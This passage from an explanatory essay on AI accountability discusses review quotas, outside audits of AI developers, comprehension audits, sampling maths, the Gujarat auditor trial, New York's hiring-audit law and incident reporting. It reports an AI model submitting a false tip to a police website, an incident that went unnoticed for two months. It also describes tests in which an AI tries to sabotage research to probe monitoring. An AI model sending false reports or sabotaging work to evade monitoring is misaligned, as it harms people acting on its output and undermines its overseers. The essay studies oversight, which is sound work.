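where the weights, w, reflect how strongly each feature affects review time. Suppose the median patent application has 15 claims, 30 pages and 20 references, and all the weights are 1. An application with 45 claims, 60 pages and 10 references has a score of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Its short reference list earns no credit, because otherwise applicants could offset a huge number of claims by citing almost nothing. An ordinary application scores 1.

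The institution also caps the total time its reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week. Unfinished work waits until the next week, so reviewers don't have to rush. This protects the quality of review but not its speed. If 120 hours of work enter the queue every week, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week and exceeds ten weeks' work within a year. The institution therefore also has to limit what enters the queue.

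Submissions within a person's quota and below a threshold score enter the queue directly. The rest must take another route, for which Naito sets four requirements:

1. Nobody judges the content of the submission.
2. The route doesn't use more reviewer time as more submissions pass through it.
3. The sender pays with the time of a person whose identity has been verified, not with money.
4. Each submission carries its own cost, so nobody can clear a batch at once.

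Naito imagines a waiting room to show that a route can meet all four. People show identification at the start and end of their wait, and receive a code that admits one submission. If the threshold score is 3 and the basic wait is two hours, an application with a score of 6 requires a four-hour wait. Someone with 100,000 AI-written applications above the threshold would need 100,000 separate waits. Naito doesn't recommend the waiting room itself, because it would burden people who are disabled, poor or far away, and hopes somebody will find a better mechanism.

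In the simulation described earlier, Flow-by-Flow delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity. The delay was between one and four years in the middle half of runs. Both the growth rates and the strength of the score's effect are assumptions, so these figures are not a forecast.

The gain disappears in most runs if the score stops reducing the load within about six years. Naito thinks applicants might learn to beat the score in one or two years, since a language model can easily shorten a text to 15 pages while keeping its scope. Reviewers would then face denser documents with low scores. Naito therefore recommends starting with quotas for verified people and a cap on reviewer time, and adding the score only if submissions become heavier.

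Even the quota may be weaker in practice than in the simulation, where it keeps total volume from exceeding twice its initial level. A limit per person guarantees this only if the number of submitters doesn't grow too much, and arXiv had a record month under such a limit. When Naito removed the limit on volume but kept the score, the median gain fell to one year. An institution could instead limit the total it accepts each month and allocate places by lottery, but some good work would then have to wait.

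### Who loses when access is limited?

Endorsement requirements disadvantage newcomers most, because they have the fewest contacts. A quota disadvantages them less, since a student with one paper has the same allowance as a famous professor. An institution could combine the two by letting anyone submit once a month without an endorsement and requiring endorsement only for additional submissions. People could use fake accounts to get around this limit unless the institution also verified identities, which would deter those who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

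Rules that save reviewers time can also burden people who don't write in English. Since February 2026, arXiv has required an English version of every paper, partly because moderators can't assess papers in languages they don't read. Physics Today reported that the announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments, a record for the server. AI translation makes the requirement easier to meet, but a moderator who treats polished, generic English as a sign of AI slop may distrust the translation.

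Delay matters most when a right or someone's safety depends on a quick decision. Naito proposes setting a submission's legal date when it arrives, so that an inventor doesn't lose priority while waiting, and giving urgent types of case their own queue. The type of proceeding, such as a request for an emergency injunction, should determine which cases enter that queue, because senders have an incentive to call their own cases urgent. Stenberg, for example, has almost never seen a researcher understate the severity of a flaw.

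Courts have less freedom than journals to make people wait or limit how often they file, because access to a court is a right. They already limit the length of appeal briefs, and a judge can require a person with a history of abusive lawsuits to get permission before filing another. Reviewing these requests takes some of the judge's time, but the requirement restricts only people who have already misused the system.

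Rich senders can afford almost any price. Under Naito's scheme, a company could hire people at $30 an hour to wait, so a four-hour wait would cost it $120. That would stop a speculative application worth $50 but not one worth $10,000. Naito accepts this because the company would at least pay for the capacity it uses. But the $120 would go to people for waiting, while a fee of the same size could pay for more review. If each fee covered the cost of a review, capacity could grow with volume for as long as the institution could find qualified reviewers. Naito rejects fees because they favour the wealthy, but waiting also favours the wealthy if they can pay others to do it. Where institutions can hire enough reviewers, fees seem better, with waivers for poorer applicants limited to a few per verified person.

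In the long run, the most important objection to limits may be that they turn away good AI-assisted work. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv has made the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time its volunteer moderators have, even though a researcher using AI can now get from a question to a result in days. A researcher who produces five sound papers a month can submit only two, while someone who produces two worthless ones can submit both.

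At curl, turning away such work would have meant a large loss. Two researchers used AI tools to list 809 possible problems, and about 15% were real and led to fixes, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. If each researcher had been limited to two reports a month, submitting the list would have taken more than 16 years. The project instead worked through it with them by arrangement. In September 2026, an Anthropic employee using the company's scanning tool reported one of the worst flaws in curl for years. The report included a working demonstration, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. A project could let people exceed its quota when they supply evidence that a computer can run, such as a test that fails because of the flaw, since these reports take much less work to check.

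## Can outside auditors hold AI developers and deployers to account?

An outside auditor can examine what a company keeps private and report on how carefully it checks its own AI work. The auditor may be no better at finding errors than the company's own staff, but doesn't gain from approving the work. After Deloitte re-examined its own welfare report, for example, the client had only the firm's word that the findings stood. An outside auditor could have repeated part of the analysis.

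### Output, system, process and people

An audit can examine four different things, and a company that passes one kind of audit may fail another.

| What the auditor examines | What an auditor could do at a consultancy | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Look up references and redo calculations in a random sample of reports | Rare errors outside the sample |
| System | Test the approved AI tool on questions with known answers | Staff who use a different tool |
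| Management process | Look for a review rule and records that staff followed it | Reviews that staff recorded but barely did |
| People | Ask the responsible partner to explain the analysis unaided | Mistakes that the partner understands and defends |

Deloitte's team used generative AI other than the tool its client had agreed to, so testing the agreed tool would not have revealed the problem. Checking a sample of the finished reports would have been more likely to reveal it.

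Auditing outputs is a good way to hold deployers to account because it measures the error rate directly. A firm can learn that skipping review is profitable after far fewer error-free checks than it would need to learn that skipping review is safe for everyone else. An auditor whose fee didn't depend on the result would have no reason to stop checking at that earlier point.

The best-known process audit is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it covers whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development. Neither company has published its statement of applicability, the document that lists which of the standard's controls it applies, so outsiders can't tell exactly what the certificates cover.

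### How deep an audit goes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed proposal for auditing developers. Auditors would have access to private information so that they could verify developers' claims about safety and security, and compare developers' practices with relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making.

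They argue for this breadth because a test of one part can mislead people about the whole. A developer might protect its public service well but keep the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly guarded server. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested. Changing a filter or giving the model a new tool can also make a test result out of date within days.

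Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026. For the last two dates, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit can establish | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, a few internal documents | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true | Already |
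| AAL-2 | Months at least | Parts of the systems' inner workings, safety records, staff interviews | Errors in company practices, but probably not fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Subtler errors and some deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | No significant deception by the company | Possibly late 2027 |

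The recommended minimum for developers of frontier models is AAL-1, and the recommended near-term goal for the most advanced companies is AAL-2. Audits at these levels don't reliably detect a company that sets out to deceive its auditor. This matters less for careless work, because a company that doesn't know about its errors isn't trying to hide them. But a company that knows its review is nominal may prefer to hide that from an auditor.

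Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from demand for audits, such as METR and Apollo Research. The levels are still useful because "an auditor approved it" can mean anything from three weeks of testing to years of unrestricted access.

### Private regulators and voluntary promises

Auditors also need oversight. An independent verification organisation is a licensed or accredited private body that checks AI developers or deployers against a standard. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license such bodies as private regulators and require developers to have one verify their compliance. The government would then need enough expertise to judge the regulators, but not enough to inspect every model itself.

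Developers may choose the most lenient regulator, so the government must be willing to withdraw regulators' licences. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke auditors' accreditation, modelled on the non-profit body that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

The main commitments in the United States have so far been voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to work with "independent auditors" to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

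The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Each company has now promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could apparently meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract for a short AAL-1 test. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

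Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside labs and require outside testing (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). An evaluator inside a lab could see internal models and how staff work, which an outsider testing the public product can't.

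### Comprehension audits, step by step

Neither company's promise includes testing whether staff understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits to test this, partly because people now comment less on each line of code in open-source AI projects. The audits are for companies that use AI to develop AI, where a misunderstood change can affect every later model.

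Auditors whose expertise is comparable to that of the company's staff first spend time learning how the company works. They then choose a contribution to examine, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of pull requests or agent runs, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it. Auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as little human review. They study the code and records before notifying the team, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to prepare. They can drop a low-risk case that wasn't chosen at random and explain why in a report.

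**Oral examination.** The contributors spend up to about 90 minutes explaining what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. At least one contributor must be able to answer each important question, but it need not be the same person each time. They don't have to explain things that no one in the field understands, such as the root causes of a model's behaviour. They must disclose anything they learned after finishing the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time.

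**Grades.** The team passes, fails, or passes on condition that it fixes less critical gaps by a deadline. One critical gap is enough to fail. If a team keeps missing the meeting, its work stays on hold until the meeting takes place.

After a failure, the company must pause every release, including internal releases, that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

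The contributors can correct a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team could study before a second examination. The pause stays in force during the appeal. A regulator, an accrediting body or an internal team could act as the board, but an internal team would be the least independent.

Passing a comprehension audit shows that people understand the work, but not that the work is good. In one of the fictional cases that accompany the proposal, a team has taken a shortcut under deadline pressure but still passes because it knows what it left out. These audits can therefore supplement tests of the model and searches for bugs, but can't replace them.

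They also depend on staff admitting what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues forbid managers to use the results for discipline or performance reviews, so that contributors don't become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. This rule will be hard to enforce when a failure delays a major release and everyone knows whose answers caused it.

### How many audits are enough?

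A company doesn't have to audit every contribution to find out whether poor understanding is common. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. Each random audit has a probability of 1 − f of choosing one that would pass. If n audits are independent, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − f)^n, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)^n.

To reach a chosen probability P, auditors need

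n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f),

rounded up. The table gives the results.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

If 25% of contributions would fail an audit, it takes 17 audits to have at least a 99% chance of finding one that fails. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90.

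These numbers hardly depend on how much the developer produces. A developer with 20,000 contributions a quarter needs about the same number of random audits as one with 500. This gives sampling a great advantage over reviewing every contribution, which takes more work as volume grows.

The advantage disappears when the danger lies in a single contribution. If one contribution in 1,000 is disastrous, 17 random audits have a 1.7% chance of selecting it. Auditors would have to look for warning signs instead, and the table does not apply to contributions chosen that way.

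The table also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and a 99% chance of finding a failure takes 29 audits instead of 17. Even after 17 random audits without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 16%. After 90 such audits, that limit is about 3%.

No developer has piloted comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a trial with 22 audits, which would give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months, or 1,000 hours in total, and the company's staff would spend about 150 hours, excluding onboarding and setting up access. The auditors would grade separately, and the trial would meet its target for agreement between them if their grades matched at least 90% of the time.

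Agreement would show that the grades are consistent, but they could still be wrong. As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, if the auditors found almost no gaps, the staff might understand their work well or the audit might be too easy. A pilot could help tell which by including a few volunteers who prepare to defend a contribution they had no part in. If the auditors passed them too, the audit would not be testing what it is supposed to.

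### When the company chooses and pays its auditor

At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits would find about four failures on average, and each could delay a release. A company that hires its own auditor would therefore have a strong reason to prefer a lenient one. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants often paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests some auditors never took them.

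Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Half kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the real cost of measuring;
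- they had an independent agency repeat a random 20% of the measurements without warning;
- in the second year, they linked auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. The changes cut false reports by 80%, to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the trial using better auditors.

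Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the strongest incentive to cut back because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Few studies of audits trace the effects of auditors' incentives all the way to the harm that the audits are meant to prevent.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Choosing auditors at random without repeating any measurements might have achieved much less. But the trial suggests that certification and rotation aren't enough on their own, since Gujarat already had both. Brundage and colleagues propose similar safeguards for AI, including disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want alternatives to having companies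 pay their own auditors, and on this evidence that may be the more important reform.

Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the plants did under the old system. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund, and an official body could assign the auditors. That body could also have a second team repeat some of the tests, which is easy if the company keeps the exact version of the model. For a comprehension audit, other examiners could grade the recording.

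AI developers may have even more influence over their auditors than the plants did, because there are so few developers. If all clients pay the same fee, an auditor with 200 clients loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, while an auditor with four loses 25%. Assigning auditors at random would reduce this pressure, but they might still hope for a job at the company they examine.

### New York's hiring audits

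An honest auditor achieves little if companies can avoid being audited. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary and notify applicants.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, but the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the audit requirement.

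*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell whether an employer without a posted audit is exempt or in breach.

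For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 116, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law. The researchers knew of no public register of audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

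The published audits probably give too favourable a picture. *Null Compliance* found that 96% of impact ratios in the reports it collected were above 0.8, but employers with bad results had the most reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. It also advances 40 of another 200 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women would be 220 out of 600, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often determine whether a ratio met the 0.8 guideline.

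In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" and criticised how the responsible department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Gujarat's regulator knew which plants needed an audit, received every report and could close a plant. New York let employers decide whether its audit law covered them, had them publish the results on their own websites and set no minimum score. An AI audit law could easily avoid the first two of these problems with a public register of covered companies and their audits. Deciding what should count as a failure will be harder, especially for general-purpose models with thousands of uses.

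### Reporting incidents between audits

Audits can't cover everything a company does, so outsiders also need to hear about failures that happen between audits. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But the incident took two months to be detected and reported, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

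The police had little chance of discovering on their own that an AI had sent the tip. Only Anthropic had the records, so the police depended on the company to notice the incident and then tell them. A law requiring notification within three days of discovery would shorten only the second step, so a company that rarely searched its records could comply and still report almost nothing.

Auditors could test the first step directly. Bodkin and colleagues discuss a proposal by Chan and colleagues for "oversight red-teaming", in which a company has an AI try to sabotage the company's research to see whether its monitoring catches the attempt. An auditor could also plant harmless but forbidden actions and measure how long the company takes to notice them. Chan and colleagues also suggest reviewing past defects to see how severe they were, how long they took to find, and whether a person or an AI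 had reviewed the work.

Without such tests, developers and deployers that monitor poorly can look better because they record fewer incidents, just as hurried review can look good when only the errors found are counted. Hiding an incident or failing to monitor for incidents should therefore carry a heavier penalty than reporting one promptly.

Tech Policy Press describes two bills in Congress. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would introduce independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and an AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress of AI incidents. Notifying Congress would not help someone harmed by an AI unless somebody also told that person. In the Philadelphia case, the police needed to know first because they were the ones who might have acted on the tip.

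### Secrecy, scarce auditors and small firms

Developers have good reason to keep some audit findings secret, because a report that describes how to steal a model or get past its safeguards would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a redacted version. The public version should at least identify who paid the auditor, what the auditor could see and which tests the company failed, so that the company can't redact those facts because they are embarrassing.

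Keeping an evaluation standard secret is harder to justify than keeping the test questions secret. Officials may need to hide particular questions so that developers can't train their models to answer them, but outsiders can't judge what a pass means if they don't know what the tests cover. In August 2026, the US government declined to publish the framework it had drawn up with developers for evaluating their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules".

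The supply of qualified auditors may be the tightest limit on outside audits. Auditors who run comprehension audits need expertise similar to that of the people they examine, and AI companies are trying to hire people with the same expertise. At the pace of the proposed pilot, two auditors complete about 26 audits a quarter. Running the 90 audits needed to detect a 5% failure rate would take about seven full-time auditors at each developer, or more than 40 across six developers. This is a small cost for companies of their size, but the field of independent auditors is new and small. Long waiting periods before people can move between developers and auditors would make auditors more independent but even scarcer.

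Critics also argue that compulsory audits protect large companies from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The concern is reasonable, because much of the cost of an audit doesn't depend on the size of the company. A $1 million audit would take 0.01% of a company's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 10% if it were $10 million. Large developers also help write the standards, and may favour rules that match what they already do.

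A law can reduce this burden by basing the depth of the audit on the possible harm. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best, which leaves out most firms that only use AI. A small developer with a very capable model would still need a thorough audit, since the harm it could do doesn't depend on its revenue. But an auditor could check a sample of a small consultancy's reports for much less money, without needing access to the inside of any model.
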